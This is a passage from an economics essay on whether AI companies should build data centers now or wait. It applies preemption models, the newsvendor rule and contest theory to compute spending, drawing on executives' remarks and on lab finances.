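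Learning from a competitor is another reason to hold back. In a model by Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, a project is either good or worthless, and news about it arrives from time to time. As soon as one firm invests, both learn the truth. Call the cost *I*, the leader's revenue from a good project *U<sub>L</sub>*, the follower's *U<sub>F</sub>*, and the probability that the project is good *p*. The leader expects *pU<sub>L</sub>* − *I*. The follower pays only if the project is good, so it expects *p*(*U<sub>F</sub>* − *I*). Leading is better when

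$$p > \frac{I}{U_L-U_F+I}$$

If investing costs 100 and a good project brings in revenue of 240 for the leader and 105 for the follower, leading becomes better once the firms think the project is more than 43% likely to be good. Below that, each would rather let the other invest first and find out whether the project is good. If the follower could receive 170, the threshold would rise to 59%. Encouraging news can therefore end a long period of waiting suddenly. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) found in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* that competition can make firms too slow instead of too fast when following is the better position.

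### When rivalry defeats waiting

These models predict different outcomes because they make different assumptions about the market. Four conditions explain most of the differences, and the worked example shows roughly how strong each has to be.

- Being first pays well. The lone early builder must get more than about 224, or the firms can wait together.
- Catching up is expensive. If a follower gets more than 111 instead of 105, it does better to wait when its rival builds.
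- Equipment doesn't get much cheaper. If building costs fall by more than 6% over the year, waiting becomes the better reply to a rival that builds. If they fall by more than 18%, both firms wait.
- Evidence arrives slowly. In the version with 220, suppose the year might pass without settling anything, in which case both firms build anyway. They can wait together only if the chance of an answer is above 93%. A sole firm worth 260 in the good case would wait for a one-in-six chance.

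A rival makes waiting much harder to justify. A sole firm can justify waiting for news that has only a one in six chance of coming, but a firm with a rival needs that chance to be 93%.

### What being first is worth in AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that network effects, data and scarce talent could let the first company to reach advanced AI capture the entire market, in which case accelerating is best whatever competitors do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) assumes that second place in the race to human-level AI is worth about zero, in a model that also includes the risk of a disaster that would strike both sides. Both arguments concern a future technology, so sales of present models can't refute them. But those sales pay for present data centers, and the first-mover advantage in selling present models is short-lived.

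*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing a line of text. A model that was among the best at release typically lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of that lost share. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18% of paid revenue but had less than 1% a year after its launch.

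OpenRouter's users are the customers who can leave most easily. Large businesses with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, models lose half their share of programming work in nine weeks but none of their share of translation. A developer also carries some of what it learned into its next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this capability loses 40% to 50% of its value in a year, far less than a single model version does.

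Short leads over rivals make being first less valuable, since the leader gains only a few months of extra sales. They also make waiting riskier, because a lab that stops improving its models loses customers within weeks. A lab may therefore have to keep improving its models without ever expecting to get far ahead.

Land and power offer a more lasting advantage, because a competitor can take the last spare capacity on a local grid. In Weeds's analysis, long-lived assets that are worth little as scrap give a first mover a persistent advantage. Cahn sees the greatest urgency among smaller companies, which fear that Amazon and Microsoft will buy up the sites, generators and cooling systems. A latecomer with money can still lease or buy a site, but scarcity will raise the price.

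Preemption therefore explains a rush for sites better than a rush for chips. This fits Anthropic's practice of securing data center space early and ordering the chips later. But most of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, which can't give it a lasting advantage over rivals. Alphabet would need another reason to buy so much of this equipment so soon, such as customers ready to use it.

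### How hard it is to catch up

Followers have been closing the gap. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding isn't just the same few companies releasing more models. For every ten points further a developer was behind the best rival in a category, such as math or coding, its next release also gained almost five points more.

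*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes the short leads mainly to gains in efficiency, which let competitors match the best models with much less computing. Followers can also learn from whatever the leader publishes or sells. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this by letting a follower close part of the remaining gap each month with methods that spread from the leader, on top of its own research. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy and the follower slows down. If the leader stops completely and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed,

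$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{initial lead}}=\frac{-\ln(1-u)}{u}$$

where *u* is the share of the follower's progress that at first comes from the leader. If *u* is 80%, catching up takes twice as long as the initial lead. A lead of six months would last about a year after the leader stopped, which matches the figures the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These used a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12.

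A leading lab could thus pause for a few months and still be ahead, and a company that fell behind could hope to recover. The chance to recover weakens the prisoner's dilemma, because it raises what a follower gets. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a tiny head start can make the other firms drop out, but only if they can't leapfrog the leader. AI companies can, so a small lead doesn't make the others give up.

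However, the followers in this evidence had kept investing rather than waiting. Meta had spent tens of billions of dollars on compute before it released Muse Wonder. The ratings show that a company can catch up in models after years of heavy investment, but not that it could do so after saving its money, when it would have no data centers of its own and be last in line for power. The worked example would need a separate value for each kind of follower, with good evidence for a value above 111 only if the company had kept investing.

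### Whether chips get cheaper

A buyer who waits a year usually gets a better chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the memory of Nvidia's data center chips, and the speed of reading it, doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. But the chips' launch prices doubled about every five years, so a given amount of memory or memory speed gets only 6% to 7% cheaper each year. If equipment is 65% of a data center's cost, waiting a year makes the whole project 4% to 5% cheaper, which is not quite enough to change the answer in the worked example.

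Computing performance improved faster than memory, so a company whose work depends mainly on raw calculation gains more by waiting. The cost of the equipment for a given amount of work would have to fall by about 28% in a year to make the whole data center 18% cheaper. But Microsoft expects memory and storage to get more expensive, so a company that postponed its order could pay more, though for a better machine.

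In theory, the prospect of better chips can be a reason to wait even when the current ones are profitable. *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), by Huisman and Kort, finds outcomes ranging from preemption to a second-mover advantage, depending on when new technologies become available. In their *Strategic Technology Adoptation Taking into Account Future Technological Improvements*, two firms can adopt the current technology or wait for a better one. If the better one is unlikely to arrive soon, they race to adopt the current one. As its arrival becomes more likely, the second firm to move starts to choose the newer technology, and eventually does better than the first. If it is almost certain to arrive soon, both firms wait.

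Better chips arrive regularly, so a company that always waited for the next one would never buy any. Hyperscalers avoid this by buying some of each generation. Microsoft may have older chips than Amazon in one building and newer ones in another, so neither is permanently the leader or the follower.

An early buyer can also recover part of its money by reselling. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips, the V100 and the A100, and fitted the curve

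$$P(t)=P_0\,e^{-(t/\tau)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the launch price, *t* the chip's age and *τ* a time scale. The exponent *β* (unrelated to the *β* in the rule for a sole firm) was above one for both chips, so they lost value at an increasing rate as they aged. An owner that sells early therefore recovers much more than one that waits. These prices come from years when demand for AI chips was growing. If demand fell short across the whole industry at once, many owners would be selling and few firms would be buying, so chip purchases would be hardest to reverse when owners most wanted to reverse them.

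### How soon the evidence arrives

The worked example favors waiting because it assumes that one year resolves all the uncertainty, whereas evidence about advanced AI arrives more slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision makers not to wait for experts to agree, because the disagreement may last until events resolve it. It also finds that forecast timelines have become shorter and closer together, so a company could learn something by waiting a year, though perhaps not enough. A company that paused from December 2026 to December 2027 would still not know whether Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation was right.

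A company that waited a year, until the end of 2027, would see four more quarters of cloud sales and know whether customers were renewing their contracts. But if its data center then took two years to build, it would open at the end of 2029, so the company would still have to forecast demand two years ahead. Waiting helps most when demand changes direction during the year, and least when growth continues and the company learns only that it should have ordered sooner.

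Much of the evidence also comes only from building. Nobody can observe how a larger model performs, or how many customers will pay for it, until a company has bought the compute to train and run it. If every company waited, they would all learn less, but a company that waits while others build can learn from their results without paying for them, as the follower does in the model by Thijssen and colleagues.

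Another company's results can only partly replace a company's own experience. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business that can deploy AI fully, wait, or run a limited pilot. If it waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own organization. A pilot costs something but makes a later deployment more valuable, and the business can still abandon the project. Similarly, a company building a data center can secure a site and install a first batch of chips before committing to the rest, which gives it longer to decide whether to spend most of the money. This approach works less well for frontier models, since a small cluster may not show what a large one can do.

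### Income lost during the wait

A company that doesn't fear rivals can still have reason to build at once if customers are ready to pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) states that a new data center's revenues and profits typically exceed its initial cost after only a few quarters. If that were generally true, even Cahn's sole company would be unwise to wait. In the worked example, it should build now if by waiting it would permanently lose income worth more than 22.7, or about 23% of the construction cost.

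Microsoft's return appears slower. Azure's revenue in July to September 2026 was about $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier, or $43 billion at a yearly rate. A year of that extra revenue, before running costs, would roughly cover the $45.2 billion that Microsoft invested in that quarter alone. The comparison is imprecise because some of the new equipment serves other products and some isn't in use yet, but it suggests that the investment will take years to pay back.

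A firm with a rival will hurry to avoid a much smaller loss of income than a firm without one. In the assurance game, building alone earns 30 and waiting together earns 31.8, so an extra income of 2 for the early builder turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. That income could come from customers the rival has no room for, as when a customer Microsoft can't serve goes to Amazon or Google.

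## Whether building too little costs more than building too much

When investors ask whether a company is building too much, its executives usually answer that building too little would be worse. They can say this without defending any one forecast. If a shortage costs much more than a surplus, a company should build for more demand than it expects.

In July 2024 Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked Alphabet's management whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He argued that falling behind in a new technology would hurt Alphabet more than overspending on it. He added that surplus infrastructure would last a long time and could serve the company's other products.

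Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that same week that many companies might be overbuilding, the Texas television station NBC DFW reported. He gave a fuller argument in October 2025 on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in seven years or more, he said, and Meta would build for the most optimistic cases. Meta would then be ready if superintelligence came early, and its advertising business would use the extra compute if superintelligence came late. At worst, Meta would slow its building for a while until it needed the capacity it already had.

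Eight days later, Sam Altman wrote that having too little computing power was a "more significant and more likely" risk to OpenAI than having too much, according to PC Gamer (2025). OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion, an average of $175 billion a year, while it expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Malay Mail's *OpenAI faces scrutiny as Sam Altman defends US$1.4t AI spending plans* (2025).

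### The newsvendor rule

The standard model of this choice takes its name from a newspaper seller, who has to decide each morning how many copies to buy, can't get more during the day and can't return the unsold ones. Let *c<sub>u</sub>* be the cost of being one copy short and *c<sub>o</sub>* the cost of having one too many. Another copy is worth buying as long as the likely loss from missing a sale is larger than the likely loss from wasting the copy. The seller should therefore stop at the quantity *q* where the chance that demand *D* is no higher than *q* reaches

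$$P(D\le q)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

If a shortage costs as much as a surplus, the seller buys enough to meet the median demand forecast. If a shortage costs three times as much, the seller buys enough to cover demand 75% of the time, and if it costs nine times as much, 90% of the time.

A company that buys too little compute loses the profit on customers it can't serve, plus the later profit from any who leave for good. If it buys too much, it loses the price of the unused machines, less whatever it can earn by putting them to other work.

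Suppose a company will need 80, 150 or 300 units of compute, depending on how soon AI pays off. The table shows what two buyers order under two forecasts. For one buyer, a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, and for the other it costs nine times as much.

| Forecast | Need 80 (late) | Need 150 | Need 300 (early) | 3-to-1 buyer orders | 9-to-1 buyer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 50% | 20% | 150 | 300 |
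| Gloomier | 45% | 50% | 5% | 150 | 150 |

Under the original forecast, 150 units are enough 80% of the time. The 3-to-1 buyer needs to have enough 75% of the time, so it orders 150. The 9-to-1 buyer needs 90%, so it has to order 300. Under the gloomier forecast, 150 units are enough 95% of the time, so the 9-to-1 buyer halves its order to 150, while the 3-to-1 buyer's order stays the same.

The 9-to-1 buyer orders 300 if the chance of the early case is above 10%, while the 3-to-1 buyer does so only if it is above 25%. Ege Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance of an upheaval in AI before 2029 falls between these thresholds.

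The 3-to-1 buyer looks indifferent to forecasts partly because the example allows only three levels of demand. Demand could instead take any positive value, following a lognormal distribution with about a two-thirds chance of landing between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. The 3-to-1 buyer would then order 1.4 times the median, and the 9-to-1 buyer, for whom a shortage is more expensive, would order 1.9 times. Both orders would still depend on the forecast, and would halve if the median forecast halved and the relative spread stayed the same.

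Greater uncertainty also raises the order. If the two-thirds range widens to between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median, the buyers order 1.7 and 2.8 times the median. Greater uncertainty leads a firm that can wait to order less, but the newspaper seller has only one chance to order.

David Cahn took Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks in 2024 as confirmation that AI spending was "driven by game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out) rather than by revenue. Under the newsvendor rule, rivalry and revenue are hard to separate. A customer who finds no capacity at Google may go to Microsoft and stay there, which makes each shortage more expensive for Google. Competition could therefore raise the cost of a shortage from three times the cost of excess capacity to nine times, without any company ignoring revenue.

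Altman said that a shortage would be both more costly and more likely than a surplus. But if a shortage costs more, a company should keep ordering until a shortage is the less likely of the two. Read literally, then, his statement implies that OpenAI had ordered too little and should go beyond $1.4 trillion. According to CIOL, an Indian technology publication, his evidence was that OpenAI was already limiting customers' use and delaying features. That is good evidence of a shortage in November 2025 but weak evidence about the early 2030s.

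### What the real cost ratio might be

None of the three executives gave a figure for the ratio, but Anthropic's accounts suggest a range. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion. If customers were waiting, another dollar of serving capacity would have brought in almost $7, so going without it would cost nearly six times as much as leaving it unused. At that ratio, Anthropic should have enough capacity to meet demand about 85% of the time.

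However, Anthropic also needs compute for research, because without research its models would soon lose their customers. Its total compute expense was 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A dollar of compute thus brought in about $1.72, so being a dollar short of compute would lose Anthropic 72 cents after compute expense, less than the dollar it would lose on unused compute. Under the rule, Anthropic would then buy enough compute to meet demand only 42% of the time. The higher ratio suits a shortage of serving capacity this month, but the lower one is more relevant to a plan for several years.

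Both estimates treat an unserved customer as lost. But a lab can also cover a shortage with short-term compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, and then the shortage costs only the difference in price. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute on a long contract, being a unit short would cost half a unit's normal price, and under the rule the lab would commit to enough compute to meet demand only a third of the time. Short-term compute is available only while someone else has machines to spare, so it helps least when the whole industry has underestimated demand.

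### Zuckerberg's premises

To gain from an early arrival of superintelligence, Meta would need a competitive model as well as compute, and it released its first frontier model a year after Zuckerberg's remarks. Even without such a model, other companies would probably pay a great deal for its compute. Zuckerberg didn't say how likely an early arrival was. If a shortage would be as costly as he suggested, a chance of 10% or 15% could be enough to justify the spending.

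Zuckerberg had some evidence that Meta could use spare capacity if superintelligence came late. He described the advertising and social media business as "compute-starved", and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, reported that a new advertising model using more compute had raised conversions (purchases and other responses to ads) on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. A year later, though, Meta's quarterly capital expenditure had risen by 80%, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion, while revenue was still growing at 26%. The extra compute may have kept growth from slowing, and some of it was not yet in use or had gone to the superintelligence lab. But the figures don't show that advertising can make profitable use of unlimited compute.

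Partial absorption would still matter. If Meta could recover two-thirds of the cost of surplus machines by using them for ads, a surplus would cost it only a third as much, and a 3-to-1 ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost would become 9 to 1. Meta would then be right to build for the early case. But like the buyer in the table, it would halve its order if the early case came to look less likely, so having other uses for the machines doesn't make a company indifferent to forecasts.

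Zuckerberg also mentioned selling spare compute to outside companies, which he said were asking for it almost every week. Such sales are a less dependable fallback than advertising, because other owners would also have spare machines to rent out if advanced AI came late.

The worst case, in which Meta pauses and grows into its capacity, would be expensive but bearable. The company described earlier, which builds for 40% growth but gets 20%, has 37% of its capacity idle after three years. If it then added nothing, demand would take another two and a half years to catch up. Under the assumptions used earlier for Alphabet, two unused years cost about 25% of the purchase price in depreciation. If everything Meta expects to buy in 2026, about $140 billion, sat unused for two years, Meta would lose about $35 billion before interest, which is less than twice its operating income of $20.5 billion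 in the third quarter of 2025.

Meta could limit the damage by stopping early. Li said the company was preparing data center sites so that it could add capacity quickly when needed. Meta can therefore avoid much of the spending on chips, though signed leases and orders reduce this freedom. But Zuckerberg's argument assumes that Meta will cut back if demand disappoints. It supports a high starting level of investment but gives no reason to stay at that level after the forecasts have failed.

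Pichai's reply also needs qualifying, because although buildings last a long time, short-lived servers were already the largest part of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2024. Alphabet does not yet know what a surplus would cost, because demand has so far prevented one. Its quarterly capital expenditure rose from $13 billion at the time of Sandler's question to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported cloud revenue growth of 82%.

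### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very capable AI sooner than most people do but still argues for restraint. He describes a "cone of uncertainty" in which a lab has to commit to data centers one or two years ahead, while the range of its possible sales keeps widening, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*.

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described the risk of buying too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To prepare for that growth, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, and it would owe $5 trillion because such contracts run for about five years. If revenue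 then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

Surprisingly small errors in the growth rate would do far worse damage. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

The example is extreme because the compute bill equals all of the expected revenue, which leaves no room for error. A lab that ordered $300 billion a year would come much closer to surviving fivefold growth. Amodei drew the same conclusion and said Anthropic was buying enough to support hundreds of billions in revenue, not trillions.

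Amodei was much surer about when advanced AI would arrive than about when it would bring in revenue. He had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI with the abilities of top experts, would exist within one to two years, and was 90% confident that it would within ten. But the trillions in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly five. New drugs, for example, would still have to be tested, approved and manufactured. Anthropic's orders therefore depended on how soon customers would pay, which Amodei could not predict to within a year.

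Patel thought this was inconsistent, since someone who really expected a country of geniuses should want the largest data center possible. If drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

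Amodei and Patel disagree mainly about how far a compute shortage would set a lab back. Amodei thinks each extra dollar of research compute adds less than the one before, so a lab with a third of its rival's compute is much less than two-thirds behind. Patel thinks that using AI to improve AI could make a lead in compute much more valuable. Amodei's answer about bankruptcy covers only some of the possible outcomes. In the table's original forecast, a rival that ordered 300 units would have too many four times out of five, and a cautious lab might then rent the surplus cheaply. The other one time in five, the rival would have twice the compute of a lab that ordered 150, when compute was worth most.

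Patel then argued that if the geniuses were one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was on a similar path. It was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling its additions each year, which would make about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry could therefore be building for short timelines even though no single lab could safely buy that much compute.

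OpenAI used its larger orders as a selling point. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI argued in the memo that the gap was widening and that compute now limited what a lab could sell.

Events in 2026 partly supported this. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have given about $24 billion by then, so demand exceeded even the growth Amodei had thought too risky to build for. Anthropic had to buy the expensive short-term compute, and its compute expense rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. It attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to this compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash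 charges for matching donations. Buying too little compute in advance cost Anthropic money, but much less than Amodei had feared it would lose by buying too much.

### Why a surplus costs a lab more

Under the newsvendor rule, each surplus machine counts as equally harmful, but the last one may bankrupt a lab that pays its bills from AI revenue.

Suppose the 9-to-1 buyer in the table is a lab, so each surplus unit costs it 1 and each missing unit costs it 9. Under the original forecast, ordering 300 has an expected cost of 141 and ordering 150 has an expected cost of 291, so the lab should order 300. Now suppose the lab goes bankrupt if it has more than 100 surplus units, and that losing the business would cost its owners a further 500. Ordering 300 would bankrupt it 80% of the time, which raises the expected cost to 541. Ordering 150 would never bankrupt it, so that expected cost stays at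 291. The lab should therefore order 150, although a hyperscaler with the same forecast and cost ratio should order 300.

Amodei has described a simpler rule. Anthropic wants to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in the "10th percentile" scenario, which has a nine in ten chance of being bettered. In the table, that scenario is the late case, with demand of 80. If each unit sold brings in twice the cost of a unit of compute, the lab can afford up to 160 units, so 150 is safe and 300 is not. A higher profit margin raises the limit, which is why Amodei calls margins a buffer.

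A lab following this rule would adjust its orders more in response to news about slow sales than to news about superintelligence. Cutting the chance of the early case from 20% to 5% would change nothing, because the lab was never building for that case. But if demand in the late case fell from 80 to 50, the most the lab could afford would drop from 160 units to 100.

A lab can at least use surplus machines for research. In Amodei's simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to earn $150 billion in revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $100 billion of service, the profit disappears and two-thirds of the compute goes to research. That research may improve the next model, but it doesn't help cover this year's compute bill.

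Anthropic's actual position is safer than the trillion-dollar example, but it has few guaranteed sales. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. By comparison, EconoTimes puts its payments at $70.7 billion for the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

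Anthropic's protection is its cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. That would last until about early 2029 if revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic met every commitment and kept its other costs at roughly $23 billion a year, and the later payments were spread evenly. So Anthropic could survive being wrong by a year, largely because it didn't order for the tenfold case. By the calculation above, Meta could leave a whole year's purchases unused for two years, and the mistake would cost it less than two quarters of operating income.

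The possibility of bankruptcy can also lead a company to take more risk. Altman wrote of OpenAI, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". If OpenAI failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and lenders and suppliers would bear the remaining losses. Owners who don't pay for the whole surplus have reason to order more than the rule allows. They should be less likely to do so the more they have to lose, and a lab that expects to be worth trillions has a strong reason to stay in business.

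### Intel's surplus and shortage

Intel shows how costly building too much can be. Under its previous chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, the chipmaker spent billions on factories in the hope that governments and outside customers would help fill them, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Intel's reasoning was close to Zuckerberg's, since it built ahead of demand to be ready for a large opportunity.

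Customers for Intel's factories came too slowly. In a July 2025 memo to employees, Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan (2025), wrote that the company had "invested too much, too soon" and that its factories were underused. Intel dropped its projects in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio, and it was cutting about 15% of its staff. Its manufacturing business lost $3.17 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $4.4 billion, according to TechTarget (2025). Idle factories account for only part of the loss, because the business was also paying to develop new manufacturing processes.

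Three months later, Intel was short of capacity. CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage* reports that the bottleneck was in Intel's older production lines, Intel 10 and Intel 7. By January 2026 the company had used up its spare inventory and was moving production from consumer chips to server chips. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, described supply as "hand-to-mouth" (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). The shortage held back revenue (CRN, *How Intel Got Caught Off Guard By A CPU Shortage Again*).

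The new sites in Germany and Poland were still plans when Tan cut back, so they could not have relieved a shortage on older lines within months, even if demand recovered soon afterward. Intel had too much of one kind of capacity and too little of another, and the surplus seems to have hurt it more than the shortage did. The surplus contributed to large losses, canceled projects and layoffs, while Zinsner called the imbalance between supply and demand "largely a win" for a company with its own factories.

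AI data centers are more flexible than chip factories, and hyperscalers have customers waiting, which Intel's new factories did not. A hyperscaler's position is most like Intel's when it builds for a use that doesn't exist yet. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, decided that the company would invest in its next manufacturing process only with confirmed customer commitments. Under that policy, Microsoft could keep building because it has orders it can't fill, but Meta couldn't justify building capacity for the earliest possible arrival of superintelligence.

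## Competing for a few dominant positions

A shortage of capacity hurts a company most if the customers it turns away never come back. If AI will have room for only a few large companies, the worst mistake is to build too little and fail to become one of them. Each company's chance also depends on what the others spend, so the fear of being left out can raise spending across the industry.

Economists study such situations as contests, in which every entrant pays its costs whether or not it wins. Architects who lose a design competition have still paid for their drawings, and a lab whose model nobody chooses has still paid to train it.

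Contests differ in how spending decides the winner. In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender always wins. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In a dollar auction, bidders can keep raising their bids after seeing what everyone else has bid.

### How much the rivals spend

The Tullock contest gives the simplest answer. Suppose *n* companies compete for a prize worth *V*. One of them spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, so its expected profit is

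$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V-x$$

It should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

$$\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\,V=1$$

If the companies are all alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends

$$x=\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

Four companies competing for a prize of 1,000 therefore spend 187.5 each, or 750 in all. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth 250, so its expected profit is 62.5. No company can raise its expected profit by changing only its own spending. If one cut its spending to 100, its chance of winning would drop to 15% and its expected profit to 51. If it spent 300, its chance would rise to 35%, but its expected profit would fall to 48. Yet if all four halved their spending, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to 156.

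As more companies enter, each one spends less but their combined spending rises. If the prize is worth 1,000, two companies spend 250 each, or half the prize in total. Ten companies spend 90 each, or nine-tenths of the prize in total.

In an all-pay auction, the same four companies would on average spend the full 1,000. A rival could beat any predictable bid by spending slightly more, so each company has to make its bid unpredictable, and competition drives the average profit to zero. Total spending varies from one auction to the next and sometimes exceeds the prize.

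The more decisive an advantage in compute is, the closer AI competition comes to an all-pay auction. Amodei and Patel disagreed about how decisive it is. If Amodei is right that extra research compute adds less and less, a lab gains less by outspending its rivals. Suppose the odds between two labs followed the square root of their spending, rather than being in proportion to their spending. A lab with a third of its rival's compute would then win 37% of the time instead of 25%, and four labs would together spend 375 on the prize of 1,000 instead of 750. If Patel is right that a lead in compute compounds, the contest is closer to an all-pay auction and the labs will spend more.

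The Tullock formula also applies when companies share a market. If four companies divide a market worth 1,000 in proportion to their spending, and all spend the same amount, each gets 250. That equals the expected value of a one-in-four chance of winning the whole market, so the calculation is the same. Companies can overspend even if none expects a monopoly, as long as most of what one company gains comes from the others.

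### If the prize comes later, or might not come

A company competing for a future prize should spend according to what the prize is worth today. The table shows what four companies would spend in a Tullock contest if they discount future money by 10% a year.

| When the prize of 1,000 arrives | Value today | Each company spends | All four spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, for certain | 1,000 | 187.5 | 750 |
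| In three years, for certain | 751 | 141 | 563 |
| In five years, for certain | 621 | 116 | 466 |
| In 13 years, for certain | 290 | 54 | 217 |
| In three years, with a 50% chance | 376 | 70 | 282 |

Moving the prize from three years away to five cuts spending by only 17%, while halving the chance that it exists cuts spending in half. A delay would have to last more than seven years to have the same effect. Executives who think advanced AI is certain to be profitable can therefore maintain most of their spending when its forecast arrival slips by a year or two.

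A delay can still lead companies to spend much less. A ten-year delay, roughly the gap between Patel's and Erdil's forecasts, cuts spending by 61%. Companies that discount the future by 20% a year, as they might for such a risky project, would cut spending by 31% in response to the two-year delay.

Annual spending, the figure investors watch, is more sensitive than total spending to how far away the prize is. If each company spreads its money evenly over the years before the prize arrives, it spends about 57 a year for a prize three years away and 31 a year for a prize five years away. The annual figure falls by 46% because the total budget is smaller and has to cover more years.

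So a contest can explain why spending is high, but it gives little support to the idea that forecasts hardly matter. Rivalry leads the four companies together to spend three-quarters of what they think the prize is worth, and their forecasts determine that value.

Rivalry also makes it harder to infer the companies' forecasts from their spending. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* discusses an estimate that the spending would be rational if AI raised productivity by 170%. The brief points out that this figure is too high if the companies are overinvesting to beat each other.

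### Bidding more than the prize is worth

Nobody expects to lose money in the Tullock contest. The dollar auction is the best-known example of people losing money anyway. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a party game in which the host auctions a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the losing bidder also has to pay. Later researchers usually study a version in which bids rise by five cents and everyone pays their own highest bid.

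Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes two bidders competing for a dollar, one of whom has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first bidder loses 95 cents by stopping, but only five cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. The second bidder then faces the same choice, and both keep bidding. Shubik advised playing the game with a large crowd at a party, before people have started to calculate.

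The bidder at 95 cents correctly ignores the money already lost and compares the cost of one more bid with the chance of winning a dollar, so this isn't the sunk cost fallacy. The earlier bids matter because they still count toward winning. The bidder needs to add only ten cents to take the lead, while a newcomer would have to pay the full $1.05. Past spending can therefore lead a company to spend more if it has left the company close to a valuable position.

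Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out how fully rational bidders would play. Once two bidders are in a duel over a dollar, the one behind raises 90% of the time. Raising costs ten cents and gives a 10% chance that the other bidder will give up the dollar, so the expected gain equals the cost. If the duel starts at ten cents, the bidding passes a dollar about one time in seven. Shubik had conjectured that the auctioneer would earn more than a dollar on average, but Ødegaard and Zheng found that the expected total payment from rational bidders at the outset is never that high.

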